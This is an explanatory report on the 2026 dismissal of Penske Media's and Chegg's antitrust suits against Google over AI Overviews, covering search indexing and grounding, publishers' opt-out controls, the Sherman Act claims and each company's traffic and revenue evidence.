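# The dismissal of Penske Media's and Chegg's antitrust suits against Google over AI Overviews

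## Google Search, AI Overviews and the antitrust law at issue

On September 30, 2026, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., dismissed two antitrust suits against Google, one by Penske Media, which publishes *Billboard*, *Variety* and *Rolling Stone*, and the other by the education company Chegg. Both objected to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows at the top of many search results pages. They said Google used its search monopoly to take their content for the summaries, which then drew visitors away from their sites. Mehta wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Reuters, quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that, in Mehta's view, the companies had described expecting traffic from Google, but no agreement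 by Google to supply it.

### From a web page to an AI Overview

Google Search is a general search engine, meaning it takes queries on any subject, whereas a site such as Expedia takes only queries about travel. It answers them from an index, a stored copy of as much of the web as Google can collect. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's March 2026 opinion in *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al*, Mehta dismissed a similar suit by two newspaper publishers and described how Google builds the index. Google's crawler for Search, a program called Googlebot, copies the HTML of a page, follows the links on it, and repeats the process on the pages it finds. It runs continuously because the web keeps changing and growing.

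When someone types a query, Google retrieves the most relevant pages from the index, ranks them by how well they respond to it, and returns links to the top ones. Ranking relies heavily on records of what earlier users did. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) lists these records: which results people click, how long they spend on the results page, and whether they return to it after clicking. The same data help Google choose which sites to put in the index and work out what a misspelled query means.

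Google's results page shows organic links, which nobody pays for, usually with a short extract from the linked page, called a snippet, under each title. It generally also shows advertisements if the query suggests that the user wants to buy something. Google and the websites in the organic results do not pay each other. Google makes its money from the advertisements, and any money a website makes comes from the users who click through to it, known as search referral traffic.

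To create an AI Overview, Google first finds pages for the query in the ordinary way. JURIST's *US federal judge rules Google must ‘unwind’ exclusive contracts* quotes a description of the next step, in which Google takes "the search results that come back" and has a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate writing) summarize them. Google feeds material from the pages to the model, which engineers call grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes an answer that draws on this material, and Google displays it above the organic links. Without grounding, the model would have only its training text to draw on, which wouldn't include that morning's news.

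One copied page can therefore serve Google in three ways:

- **Indexing.** Google stores the page so that a link to it can appear when someone searches. This is the use that publishers want.
- **Training.** Google adjusts a model's internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting text like the page's. The newspaper publishers in *Helena* complained that they could not take content back once Google had trained on it.
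- **Grounding.** Google gives the page to a finished model as material for one particular answer, and does so again whenever another query calls for it.

Google can ground an AI Overview only in pages it has indexed, because it cannot retrieve others. Most of the publishers' difficulty stems from this dependence on indexing.

### What a publisher could switch off

A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to list what crawlers may not fetch, and tags on a page to limit what Google may do with that page after fetching it.

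Google applied the same robots.txt rules, those for Googlebot, to both Search and AI Overviews, so a site could not use robots.txt to block AI Overviews alone. *AI features and your website*, Google's guide for site owners, gives the reason that AI is "integral to how Search functions." A stored copy of the guide from September 2025, the month Penske sued, has the same wording. A publisher that blocked Googlebot to keep its work out of the summaries also gave up its place in Search. The noindex tag had much the same effect for a single page.

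The milder tool was nosnippet, which asks Google to show no extract from a page. According to PPC Land's *Google adds AI Mode to robots meta tag documentation* (2025), Google's March 2025 documentation applied the tag to ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode, a more conversational form of search that Google was then testing. The tag would prevent Google from using the content as "a direct input" to the AI features, which covers grounding but appears not to cover training. But the tag also removes the snippet from the ordinary listing, as the marketing firm PinMeTo explains in *Google details how to control content in AI search*.

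Site owners can name Google-Extended in robots.txt to limit the use of their content for training and grounding in some of Google's other systems, such as the Gemini chatbot. It does not affect Search, so site owners could not use it to keep their content out of AI Overviews.

| Control | Listing on the results page | Grounding of AI Overviews | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Lost in practice | Stops | No new copies; earlier training stands |
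| noindex | Lost | Stops | Outside the rule |
| nosnippet | Link stays, extract goes | Stops, as direct input | Apparently outside the rule |
| Google-Extended | Unchanged | Continues | Stops for some products other than Search |

None of these settings let a publisher keep a full listing in Search while keeping its work out of AI Overviews. With data-nosnippet, a more selective version of nosnippet, a publisher could withhold most of an article and leave a paragraph for the listing, but the AI Overview could then use that paragraph too. In *How to remove content and links from Google AI Overviews*, the search consultancy GSQi recalls "a lot of confusion" over whether these controls would work at all.

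The harm to sites that used nosnippet is less clear than either side tends to suggest. The *Helena* publishers alleged that Google demoted sites that opted out, so that they lost their organic links at the top of the results page. According to Google's documentation, the link keeps its place but loses its extract. A link without text beneath it probably draws fewer clicks, but that is a different injury from demotion, and Mehta had no occasion to test either account. Google had no switch that took a site out of the AI features and left its other listings alone until June 2026, when it began the test that *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes.

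### Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the basic American antitrust statute. Section 1 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have long confined it to unreasonable restraints. All three require at least two parties. Two airlines that agree to fix their fares violate Section 1, but an airline that doubles its own fares without agreeing with anyone does not. A Section 1 plaintiff must therefore identify an agreement before arguing about its effects.

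Section 2 prohibits monopolizing and attempting to monopolize, which a single firm can do alone, and conspiring to monopolize, which requires at least one other party. In *Helena*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia used the Supreme Court's two-part test for monopolization. The firm must hold monopoly power in a defined market, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competition, and it must have acquired or kept that power willfully. Direct proof of monopoly power is rare, so courts usually infer it from a dominant share of a market that newcomers find hard to enter.

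A monopoly is not illegal if a company gained it by offering a better product, even if the company holds 90% of the market. The plaintiff must also identify conduct other than competition on the merits that helped to create or preserve the monopoly. This is the hard part of a Section 2 claim, just as finding the agreement is the hard part of a Section 1 claim.

A complaint about AI Overviews can challenge either a deal or Google's own decision. Suppose Google will index a publisher's pages only if it can also use them in its summaries. This requirement can be viewed as a condition in a deal. It might then be tying (supplying one product only to customers who also take a second) or reciprocal dealing (supplying another party only if it gives something in return). Plaintiffs usually bring such claims under Section 1, which requires a deal. The requirement can also be viewed as Google's own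 decision about which sites to list and on what terms. That looks more like a refusal to deal, a firm's choice not to do business with another or not on the other's terms. US antitrust law seldom punishes such refusals, even by a monopolist. Under either theory, a private company also needs antitrust standing, which means it must have suffered the kind of harm that the law exists to prevent.

### The government's search case

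Chegg and Penske could draw on Mehta's earlier finding that Google had monopoly power. The United States and eleven states sued Google in 2020 under Section 2, and another 38 jurisdictions, led by Colorado, brought a suit that the court joined to theirs. After a ten-week trial, Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024.

He first defined a market for general search services, because no other product both answers queries of every kind and directs users elsewhere on the web. Google handled 89.2% of US queries in that market, and nearly 95% of those on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing was second, with about 6%. A newcomer faced enormous capital costs, Google's famous brand, and Google's hold on the ways people reach a search engine.

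Mehta found that Google had illegally kept its hold on search by paying browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the exclusive preset search engine. Few users change the preset, and about half of US queries went through the browsers and devices under these contracts. By 2021 the payments came to $26.3 billion a year, almost four times all of Google's other search costs combined. The contracts deprived rivals of users and of the data those users generate, which rivals needed to improve enough to win the next contract. Google used thirteen months of user data for one of its ranking signals, an amount Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to gather. Mehta also found that the payments to Apple, $20 billion in 2022, gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

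This account of the harm concerns rival search engines and, through them, users and advertisers, not publishers. Chegg and Penske could rely on the finding that Google had a monopoly, but the distribution contracts had little to do with their complaints, so they had to identify other unlawful conduct that affected publishers.

Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment on December 5. He banned the exclusive terms. Google may still pay Apple and others for default placement, provided that those companies can change the default every year and choose different ones for, say, private browsing. Google must give rivals that meet certain standards a one-time snapshot of some of its index data, along with some of its data on users. It must also supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years. Companies that make generative AI products can qualify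 if they plan to compete in search. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban the payments outright, the latter because a ban might harm the companies receiving them. The remedies give websites no control over AI Overviews.

Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice on January 16, 2026, and asked to pause the duties to share data and supply results, as its vice president Lee-Anne Mulholland explained that day in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026). The government wants the payment ban that Mehta refused. Without it, the states argue in a passage quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's main argument, that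 "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Google also disputes that a market for general search services exists. A win on that point would remove the monopoly on which publishers have built their suits.

In October 2026 the two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date when the Justice Department filed its brief on October 21. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) estimates that the court usually decides about a year after a notice of appeal. That would mean a decision in January 2027, which now looks early given the proposed argument date.

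### What a judge can decide on a motion to dismiss

Google moved to dismiss Chegg's and Penske's suits. A motion to dismiss comes before discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, so the judge has little to consider besides the complaint. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would give the plaintiff a valid claim.

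Mehta sets out the rules for deciding a motion to dismiss in *Helena*. He must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and read the complaint in the plaintiff's favor, and the claim must then be "plausible on its face". He need not accept a legal conclusion phrased as a fact, or an inference that the alleged facts do not support. In 2007 the Supreme Court noted that antitrust discovery can be very expensive and said trial judges may insist on some specificity in the complaint before letting a large case go ahead.

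Whether a judge treats an allegation as a fact or a conclusion can decide a case. The *Helena* publishers alleged a "transactional arrangement" in which they gave Google content in return for traffic. Mehta called this a legal conclusion because they described no written or oral agreement. They also put Google's share of online news at 66% by counting every visit to Google.com and YouTube, including visits to watch old music videos. He called that inference "utterly fanciful".

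The judge was less strict about numbers in *Fotobom*, an earlier suit against Google over keyboard apps for Android phones. He found it a "close call" whether the plaintiff had shown a market share above 50%, but let the allegation stand. The plaintiff had download figures and evidence that phones came with Google's keyboard preinstalled. Disputes over whether data are reliable are normally left to experts at a later stage. A judge can throw out the allegation early only when the data, taken as true, still do not support the claim.

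Plaintiffs also cannot amend a complaint through their arguments on a motion. When the *Helena* publishers responded to Google's motion, they tried to change their claim about which product Google had tied to which, but Mehta held them to the claim they had first filed.

A dismissal therefore doesn't settle the disputed facts. For Google's motions, the court assumed that Chegg's and Penske's allegations about their lost visitors were true, and Google had to show that it would win anyway.

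## Penske Media's case against Google

Penske Media, founded in 2003 and based in Los Angeles, owns more than 25 print and digital titles, including *Billboard*, *Variety*, *Rolling Stone*, *The Hollywood Reporter*, the fashion daily *WWD* and the art magazine *Artforum*. According to Penske Media Corporation's *Complaint* (2025), the company employs nearly 800 people in publishing, and its sites draw more than 120 million visitors a month in the United States.

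Much of what Penske publishes is free to read, so it makes its money from visits. Advertisers pay by the number of ads shown. Shops pay a commission when a reader buys a product through a link in an article, such as *Rolling Stone*'s guide to wireless earbuds. Some titles also sell subscriptions, but readers often want to sample the articles before they pay. In recent years, Google has supplied almost all of Penske's search referral traffic and roughly half of its total traffic.

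Penske sued on September 12, 2025, ten days after Mehta issued his remedies opinion in the government's search case. He described publishers in that opinion as "caught between a rock and a hard place" over AI Overviews. But he refused the government's request to make Google offer publishers an opt-out, partly because the record held too little evidence on the subject and partly because the violation he had found concerned Google's contracts with browser and phone companies. Penske quoted him at length. Search Engine Land's *Penske Media sues Google, says AI Overviews hurt revenue, traffic* calls the suit the first by a major US publisher over AI Overviews, though Chegg had already sued that February on the same main theory.

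Google moved to dismiss on November 6, according to The Fashion Law's *Penske Media Corporation v. Google LLC*. Penske then amended its complaint to add a claim that Google ties its search engine to AI Overviews, as MLex's *Publishers add tying claim in amended US antitrust complaint against Google* (2025) reported on December 4. Google moved to dismiss the amended complaint as well. Penske opposed that motion on February 12, 2026, in its fullest statement of the case, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026).

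Penske sued Google under antitrust law, though a publisher whose work has been copied would normally sue for copyright infringement. Mailyn Fidler, a law professor quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Creative Approach Behind Penske’s AI Lawsuit* (2025), thinks a copyright claim would be hard to win because AI Overviews don't directly take the language of the articles behind them. Penske accepts in its complaint that the summaries often are not "substantially similar" to the works they draw on, which is the similarity that copyright law looks for. Another law professor, John Mark Newman, told the magazine that federal enforcers used Penske's main antitrust theory, reciprocal dealing, against large conglomerates in the 1960s.

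### The "fundamental fair exchange"

Penske says Google broke a bargain that had supported the open web for years. Penske calls this bargain the "fundamental fair exchange", a phrase from a post Google published in June 2020. In that post, Google wrote that it crawls, indexes and links to websites, which gain "free traffic" from people interested in what they offer.

Penske describes this as a trade without money, in which Google supplies visits and publishers supply copies of their pages. Before AI Overviews, publishers did at least get readers, but Penske thinks the terms were already poor because Google earned a fortune from advertisements on its results pages and paid nothing for the material that made those pages useful. Penske takes the price of zero as a sign of monopsony, the power of a dominant buyer to push down what it pays.

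Penske argues that AI Overviews made the trade worse for publishers because Google still pays nothing for their content but uses it in more ways and sends back fewer visits. The complaint includes a screenshot of an AI Overview that paraphrased a *WWD* article, the top organic result for the query. The summary showed no link to *WWD* until the user expanded it, which a user satisfied with the short answer had little reason to do.

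Some of Penske's best evidence comes from inside Google. In a July 2023 presentation, Marc Najork, a scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that "Direct answers reduce search referral traffic" and hurt publishers' ability to make money. Documents from the government's case show that in April 2024 Google considered how much control to give publishers. It drew a "hard red line" against letting them opt out of grounding, which it saw as "evolving into a space for monetization". One document also includes the phrase "is considered a forced choice", but the quoted words don't make clear who held that view.

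If Penske reads these documents correctly, Google considered a separate control and had a commercial reason to withhold it. The documents are much weaker evidence that Google ever owed publishers any visits. To show that, Penske relies on Google's public statements and on years of crawling and linking. It cites no signed contract, and its complaint describes an "expectation" that results pages will send readers to Penske's sites.

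### Content as the price of a listing

Penske's main claim is that Google engages in coercive reciprocal dealing, which it says violates both Section 1 and Section 2 of the Sherman Act. The argument in Penske Media Corporation's brief goes like this:

1. Google controls search referral traffic. Penske treats these visits as a market of their own, because people who search are looking for something in particular. Social media can't supply the same readers, and people can type in a site's address only if they already know it. Since Google dominates general search, it also dominates the supply of these visits.
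2. Google attaches a condition to the visits. It will send them only to publishers who also supply content for republishing, training and grounding. Republishing here means showing excerpts that answer a query on the results page itself, as Google does in its Featured Snippets.
3. Content for each of these uses is a separate product with buyers of its own. Some AI companies have paid flat fees for training material. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, has offered publishers a share of revenue when its answers cite them. The *Washington Post* agreed to let OpenAI show summaries and quotes from its reporting, and its announcement did not mention training.
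4. Google pays nothing for any of the three. If several search engines competed for publishers' pages, a publisher could turn down one that made this demand and get its visits from the others. Penske says it has no such alternative, because Google's unlawful contracts kept rival search engines small.
5. Competition suffers as a result. Google's rivals must pay for material that Google gets free, which helps Google keep its monopoly as search turns into AI-written answers. Publishers, meanwhile, have less money to spend on original work.

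Section 1 requires an agreement, and Penske argues that a publisher's acceptance of Google's terms counts as one even when it is forced. It says that when Google forces publishers across the industry to accept its terms, the result is a "combination" of the kind the statute forbids.

Penske wants the court to treat the arrangement as illegal per se, meaning without a full inquiry into its effects, as courts have often done with tying. If the court declines, Penske argues that the arrangement is still illegal under the rule of reason, which requires a court to decide whether a practice harms competition on balance.

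Google calls its conduct a lawful refusal to deal on Penske's preferred terms, according to Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al*. Penske replies that it is challenging a condition Google puts on dealing. It also says the usual concern about forcing a company to help its competitors does not apply, because in search Penske is Google's supplier and is not asking to share Google's facilities. That argument fits somewhat awkwardly with Penske's claim that Google competes with it in online publishing. As a fallback, Penske invokes an exception for monopolists that abandon an established course of dealing, which it says Google did by changing the terms of the exchange.

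### The forced choice in numbers

A publisher might accept terms it hates to keep its traffic from Google. To use invented figures, suppose a publisher gets ten million visits a month, each worth two cents, and so earns $200,000. If half of those visits come from Google, blocking Google would cost the publisher $100,000 a month.

| Share of Google visits lost to AI Overviews | Monthly revenue if it stays in Search | Monthly revenue if it blocks Google | Cost of blocking |
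|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 25% | $175,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| 60% | $140,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| 90% | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

Staying earns the publisher more than blocking in every row except the last. If *G* is what the publisher used to earn from Google's visitors and *L* is the share of them it has lost, staying earns *G*(1 − *L*) more than blocking, which is above zero for any loss short of 100%. At a loss of 60%, the publisher earns $60,000 a month less than before, and would lose another $40,000 a month by blocking.

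A publisher that blocked Google might win back some of those readers through other search engines or direct visits. If a tenth of its original Google visits came back this way, staying in Search would still earn it more until the loss reached 90%. Licensing income could also make blocking the better choice, but only if the publisher could not earn that income while staying in Search. At a loss of 25%, it would need more than $75,000 a month in such income. Blocking Google would not stop the summaries either, since Google could often write them from other publishers' pages.

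This example doesn't prove coercion by itself, because staying would beat blocking even if the search engine were tiny. Coercion depends on how much the publisher would lose by leaving. Suppose a small search engine that sent only 5% as many visits as Google made the same demand. At a 25% loss, blocking it would cost $3,750 a month instead of $75,000. The publisher could afford to refuse and hold out for a fee, and the small engine might well pay, because it needs good pages more than Google needs any one publisher's. Penske quotes OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, who testified that OpenAI lacks Google's "leverage" because it sends publishers less traffic.

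The example leaves out nosnippet, the tag that keeps a page's link but removes the excerpt beneath it. Penske alleges that publishers lost more visits by using the tag than by allowing excerpts, but gives no figures. Even if that is true, Penske overstates its case when it says its "only option" was to leave Google Search entirely.

Penske also argued that a proper opt-out would not end the pressure on publishers to opt in. AI Overviews appear at the top of the page and often contain links. A publisher that opted out while its competitors stayed in would lose its chance at those links and still appear below the summary. Each publisher would therefore opt in, even if all of them would be better off staying out together. This account is plausible, but it partly supports Google's claim that any pressure comes from publishers competing with one another for readers. Penske responds that Google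 chose to put the summaries first.

### Underpayment and lost visits

Penske claims two injuries. It says it is injured as a supplier of content, because Google pays nothing for material that Penske could otherwise license. It also says it is injured as a recipient of search referral traffic, because it gets fewer visits and so earns less from advertisements, commissions and subscriptions. Either injury could occur without the other. Even if AI Overviews did not reduce its traffic, Penske could still complain that Google should have paid for its content.

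Penske argues that Google underpays for content by pointing to AI companies that lack a search monopoly and pay publishers. It cites OpenAI's deal with the German publisher Axel Springer, reportedly worth "tens of millions" of dollars, and others with the Associated Press, Condé Nast and News Corp. Amazon licensed material from the *New York Times* to train its models. The Association of American Publishers counted more than 50 AI licensing deals for text. Google itself was discussing licenses with news publishers by July 2025. Penske infers that AI companies would pay for its content in a competitive market, and that Google can refuse to pay because it is a monopolist.

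These deals are good evidence that AI companies value the content, but weaker evidence of what Google would pay if it had real competition. Penske acknowledges that AI companies pay "some (but not all)" publishers, and the parties seldom disclose their terms. A famous publisher may also get a deal that a smaller one would not. But at this stage Penske did not have to prove a price, only make it plausible that the price would be above zero, and the deals seem enough for that.

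Penske gives few figures for its own lost visits. It says clicks from Google have fallen significantly since AI Overviews began, and it cites outside studies that found the same for other sites. Among searches that returned a link to a Penske site, the share that also produced an AI Overview rose to about 20% between late 2024 and early 2025. By the end of 2024, Penske's affiliate revenue from search had fallen by more than a third from its peak.

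The timing of the drop in affiliate revenue doesn't fit very well with AI Overviews as the cause. The drop had already happened by the end of 2024, when AI Overviews were still spreading across the searches that lead to Penske's sites. Penske blames the drop on fewer referrals from Google Search, but it doesn't separate AI Overviews from other possible causes or say when the revenue peaked. A trial would have had to determine whether AI Overviews caused the drop.

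Penske also says the damage will spread beyond its own business. Publishers that lose readers earn less, hire fewer reporters and publish less, so they lose more readers. Eventually search gets worse too, because Google has less good material to find. Penske needed an argument like this because a plaintiff must plead harm to competition, not just to itself. The weak point is the prediction that Google would let its own search engine get worse. Penske answers in its brief that the decline follows from ordinary supply and demand.

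### The other claims

The amended complaint contains five more claims. The first four are under Section 2.

- **Monopoly maintenance:** Google protects its monopoly in general search services by taking free of charge the content that its rivals have to buy.
- **Tying:** Google gives people its search engine only with AI Overviews included, so the customer under pressure in this claim is the person searching, not the publisher.
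- **Monopoly leveraging:** Google uses its power over search to gain an advantage in online publishing, where its summaries compete with publishers' articles.
- **Attempted monopolization:** Google is trying to take over online publishing and has a dangerous probability of success.
- **Unjust enrichment:** Google has profited unfairly from Penske's work and should pay for it, a claim under general common law that does not require an antitrust violation.

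The monopoly maintenance claim is closest to what Mehta had already found, because it concerns the same monopoly. The attempted monopolization claim looks much harder to establish. Penske defines online publishing to include news articles, periodicals, reports and other information online, which puts Google in competition with the *New York Times*, Hearst, Condé Nast and many others. To show that Google already has a significant share, Penske says that more than 80% of searches with an AI Overview end without a click, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the country's online reading happens on Google. Penske also admits that some courts doubt whether monopoly leveraging is still a separate claim.

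Penske asked for a jury trial, triple damages, an order stopping the conduct, and repayment of what Google gained from Penske's content, according to SiliconANGLE's *Penske Media sues Google over AI summaries, claims abuse of search monopoly* (2025). In the February brief, it also asked for permission to amend any claims Mehta was inclined to dismiss. It said that new data on lost clicks and new licensing deals kept appearing, and that it had not yet had a chance to revise the tying claim in response to Google's objections.

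## Chegg's case against Google

Chegg sued Google more than six months before Penske did, on the same main theory of reciprocal dealing. But Chegg mostly sells homework help to college students. Its business was already shrinking when Google began showing AI Overviews widely, so the cause of its losses is much less clear than their size.

### Homework answers and the students who search for them

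Chegg started as a textbook-rental company and later moved into online homework help (Morris, 2025, *Online education company Chegg sues Google*). Its main product is now Chegg Study, a subscription that gives students step-by-step solutions to their questions. The solutions come from human experts, calculation software and AI. Chegg also sells language lessons and job-training courses. On the day it sued Google, Chegg (2025) reported 2024 revenue of $617.6 million, 89% of it from subscriptions.

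Chegg keeps a database of questions it has already answered, which held 135 million questions according to EMARKETER's *Chegg vs. Google*. A student stuck on a chemistry problem could search for it online, find Chegg's page and subscribe. Chegg says in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for 2025, that the size and quality of its catalog bring in unpaid traffic, and that it has depended on search engines for a significant amount of its traffic. It also constantly needs new customers because existing ones graduate.

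### The course of the suit

Chegg filed its complaint in Washington on February 24, 2025. ConsumerAffairs' *Chegg sues Google, claims AI search is harming digital publishers* calls it one of the first antitrust suits by a single company against Google over AI. The newspaper publishers in *Helena* had sued in 2023, but on behalf of the whole news industry.

Chegg sued Google for reciprocal dealing, monopoly maintenance and unjust enrichment, and Penske later brought all three claims. According to paragraphs quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Chegg v. Google complaint* (2025), Chegg's objections included the use of its content in a Featured Snippets format called "Questions and Answers". That format is close to what Chegg sells.

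The complaint included a screenshot of an AI Overview that used details from a Chegg page without crediting Chegg, according to Engadget's *Educational tech company Chegg sues Google over AI Overviews*. The page appeared lower in the results. Google responded that AI Overviews "send traffic to a greater diversity of sites". That could be true even if Chegg lost half its visitors, since many other sites could each have gained a little traffic.

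Chegg responded to Google's first motion to dismiss by amending its complaint. Google moved to dismiss the amended complaint on July 25, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss Chegg's US amended antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025). Chegg filed its opposition on August 29. It argued, as Penske would later, that Google had shut out rival search engines, leaving Chegg "no meaningful alternative", according to MLex's *Chegg urges US judge to reject Google's move to dismiss antitrust case* (2025).

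This argument relied on the government's search case. In its reply of September 19, Google objected that Chegg was presenting its claims as a "natural outgrowth" of the government's (MLex, *Google files reply for dismissing Chegg's US antitrust claims over AI answers*, 2025). Mehta dismissed the suit just over a year later.

### Chegg's figures before and after AI Overviews

Chegg dates the change to August 2024, when Google began to expand AI Overviews significantly, including for homework questions. It most often cites its traffic from non-subscribers, which fell 8% year over year in the second quarter of 2024 and 49% year over year in January 2025.

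For every 100 of these visits in January 2024, Chegg had 51 a year later. If the decline had stayed at 8%, it would have had 92. The difference of 41 visits is a rough upper limit on the loss due to AI Overviews, because it also includes the effect of anything else that changed in those months.

Revenue fell more slowly at first. The 2024 figures in the table below come from Chegg's results for that year, and the 2026 figures come from Chegg (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). The first row is the full year minus the fourth quarter, so its percentage is approximate.

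| Period | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2024 | $474.1 million | about −10% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $143.5 million | −24% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $51.8 million | −51% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $46.5 million | −40% |

In a period mostly before the August expansion, Chegg's revenue was falling by about 10% a year. By the end of 2024, it was falling more than twice as fast, and Chegg had 3.6 million subscribers, 21% fewer than a year earlier. Chegg expects revenue of $38 million to $40 million in the last quarter of 2026, little more than 25% of its revenue in the same quarter of 2024.

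One reason subscribers fell by less than traffic is that a subscription business loses subscribers gradually after its traffic drops. To use invented figures, suppose 100,000 people subscribe each month and 10% of all subscribers leave. The total settles at 1,000,000, when as many people leave as join. If half the visitors disappear and sign-ups drop to 51,000 a month, the total falls to about 770,000 after six months and 650,000 after a year, and eventually settles at 510,000.

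Because of this delay, some of the revenue Chegg lost in 2025 and 2026 probably resulted from visits it lost in 2024. The delay can't explain the whole loss, because the total in the example falls by only another 15% in the second year, while Chegg's revenue halved between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Sign-ups must have kept falling, unless existing subscribers were leaving much faster, and Chegg says they weren't.

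The share price is much less useful as evidence about AI Overviews. It rose above $113 in early 2021, when the pandemic had students working from home, and demand fell once they went back to class. In 2023 the share price halved after Chegg said that customers were turning to ChatGPT. It lost another third, to just above $1, after Chegg filed its suit and announced its results.

### Students who left for ChatGPT

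Dan Rosensweig, then Chegg's chief executive, blamed AI long before the company blamed Google. Morris recalls that in 2023 Rosensweig called himself the "poster child for getting your ass kicked in the public markets by AI". He could not have meant AI Overviews, because Google had not yet launched them.

His successor, Nathan Schultz, blamed Google almost entirely when Chegg sued. He said Chegg "would not need to review strategic alternatives" if Google hadn't launched AI Overviews. He also told investors that the disruption from generative AI had "started to stabilize". The traffic figures partly support this account. In the second quarter of 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, Chegg's non-subscriber traffic was down only 8%. The decline then became much steeper, and the launch of AI Overviews fits the timing of that change.

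But chatbots were also improving in those months, and a new school year began, which is when many students pick their study tools. Chegg's later filings also don't fit Schultz's account well. In its annual report for 2025, Chegg says that students are "increasingly turning to generative AI" for homework and exams, and that many see ChatGPT as a strong alternative to Chegg. It attributes that year's layoffs to increased competition and students' adoption of generative AI products, without naming Google in that passage. Neither the annual report nor the lawsuit announcement is conclusive, because a company has reason to list every danger when it warns investors and to blame the defendant when it announces a lawsuit.

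The annual report also mentions a cause largely unrelated to either explanation, a recent drop in Chegg's search rankings. A page that falls from second place to ninth loses clicks whether or not Google puts a summary at the top.

Chegg's retention of subscribers helps its case a little. AI Overviews should mainly affect students who haven't found Chegg yet, because subscribers can go straight to the site, while ChatGPT could tempt both groups. Chegg reported slightly better retention for 2024, despite a temporary dip in November and December, and "very strong" monthly retention for Chegg Study in mid-2026. This would be expected if the problem lay in search, but also if students who preferred ChatGPT never subscribed, leaving Chegg with the customers who like it best.

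Comparing the two parts of Chegg's business helps even less in separating the effect of AI Overviews from that of ChatGPT. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from academic services fell by half from a year earlier, to $30.0 million, while revenue from language and job-skills courses fell by only 6%. The decline was concentrated in homework help, but both ChatGPT and AI Overviews answer homework questions.

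Google gives site owners better data on how often their links appeared in search results and how often people clicked them. If students had stopped searching and gone to ChatGPT instead, Chegg's links should have appeared less often, whereas if AI Overviews were the main cause of the lost traffic, the links should have kept appearing while clicks fell. Chegg's headline figure for non-subscriber traffic can't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts only people who reached the site. Mehta dismissed the suit before either side had to produce such evidence.

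ChatGPT and AI Overviews probably both hurt Chegg, with ChatGPT coming first and AI Overviews speeding up the loss of free traffic. Having two causes would not have defeated Chegg's case, since an antitrust plaintiff has to show only that the violation was a material cause of its losses, but it would have made the damages very hard to calculate.

### How Chegg differs from a news publisher

Penske earns a little from each visit, mostly through advertisements. Chegg earns little from a visit unless the visitor subscribes, but a subscriber may pay for months. When Chegg loses a visitor to an AI Overview, it loses the chance of those payments.

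Chegg's content is also easier to replace than Penske's. A reader may click through to a *Rolling Stone* interview after seeing a summary, because the summary leaves out most of what makes it worth reading. A student who wants a worked answer to a physics problem may need nothing more once Google has displayed it. This makes it quite plausible that AI Overviews took a larger share of Chegg's visits than of Penske's. But it also strengthens the rival explanation that Chegg lost students to chatbots, because a chatbot can solve a standard physics problem from its training alone, without the original reporting that an interview requires.

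Publishers that rely on advertising and licensing also seem to have had more room to adjust. People Inc., which owns *People* and Allrecipes, lost 26% of its core web sessions (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). Its digital advertising revenue fell by only 8%, and its licensing revenue rose 49% to $52.7 million, more than Chegg's entire revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

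Chegg has also tried licensing its content, which it listed among its smaller sources of revenue in its results for the third quarter of 2025 (Chegg, 2025). These deals support its argument that Google was taking something other companies would pay for. But Chegg warns investors that the buyers may use its content to train AI models that compete with it.

### Layoffs and a new line of business

Chegg laid off more than 700 people in two rounds in 2024. It announced two more rounds in May and October 2025, which cut about 640 jobs, or roughly 56% of the workforce. By the end of 2025 it had 595 employees, more than two-thirds of them outside the United States, and it had no American headquarters.

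When it sued, Chegg hired Goldman Sachs to look for alternatives, including selling the company or taking it private. It was still publicly traded in mid-2026. Rosensweig, who had stepped down as chief executive in June 2024, returned to the job in 2025. By early 2026 the share price had fallen below the New York Stock Exchange's $1 minimum, and Chegg was considering a reverse stock split, which merges several shares into one to raise the price.

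Rosensweig now wants to turn Chegg into an "employability business". In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Chegg described a service that would find internships and jobs for students, tailor their résumés and submit their applications. The company launched it in September on its site Internships.com, which more than 100,000 people had visited by November 3. Three colleges were running pilots.

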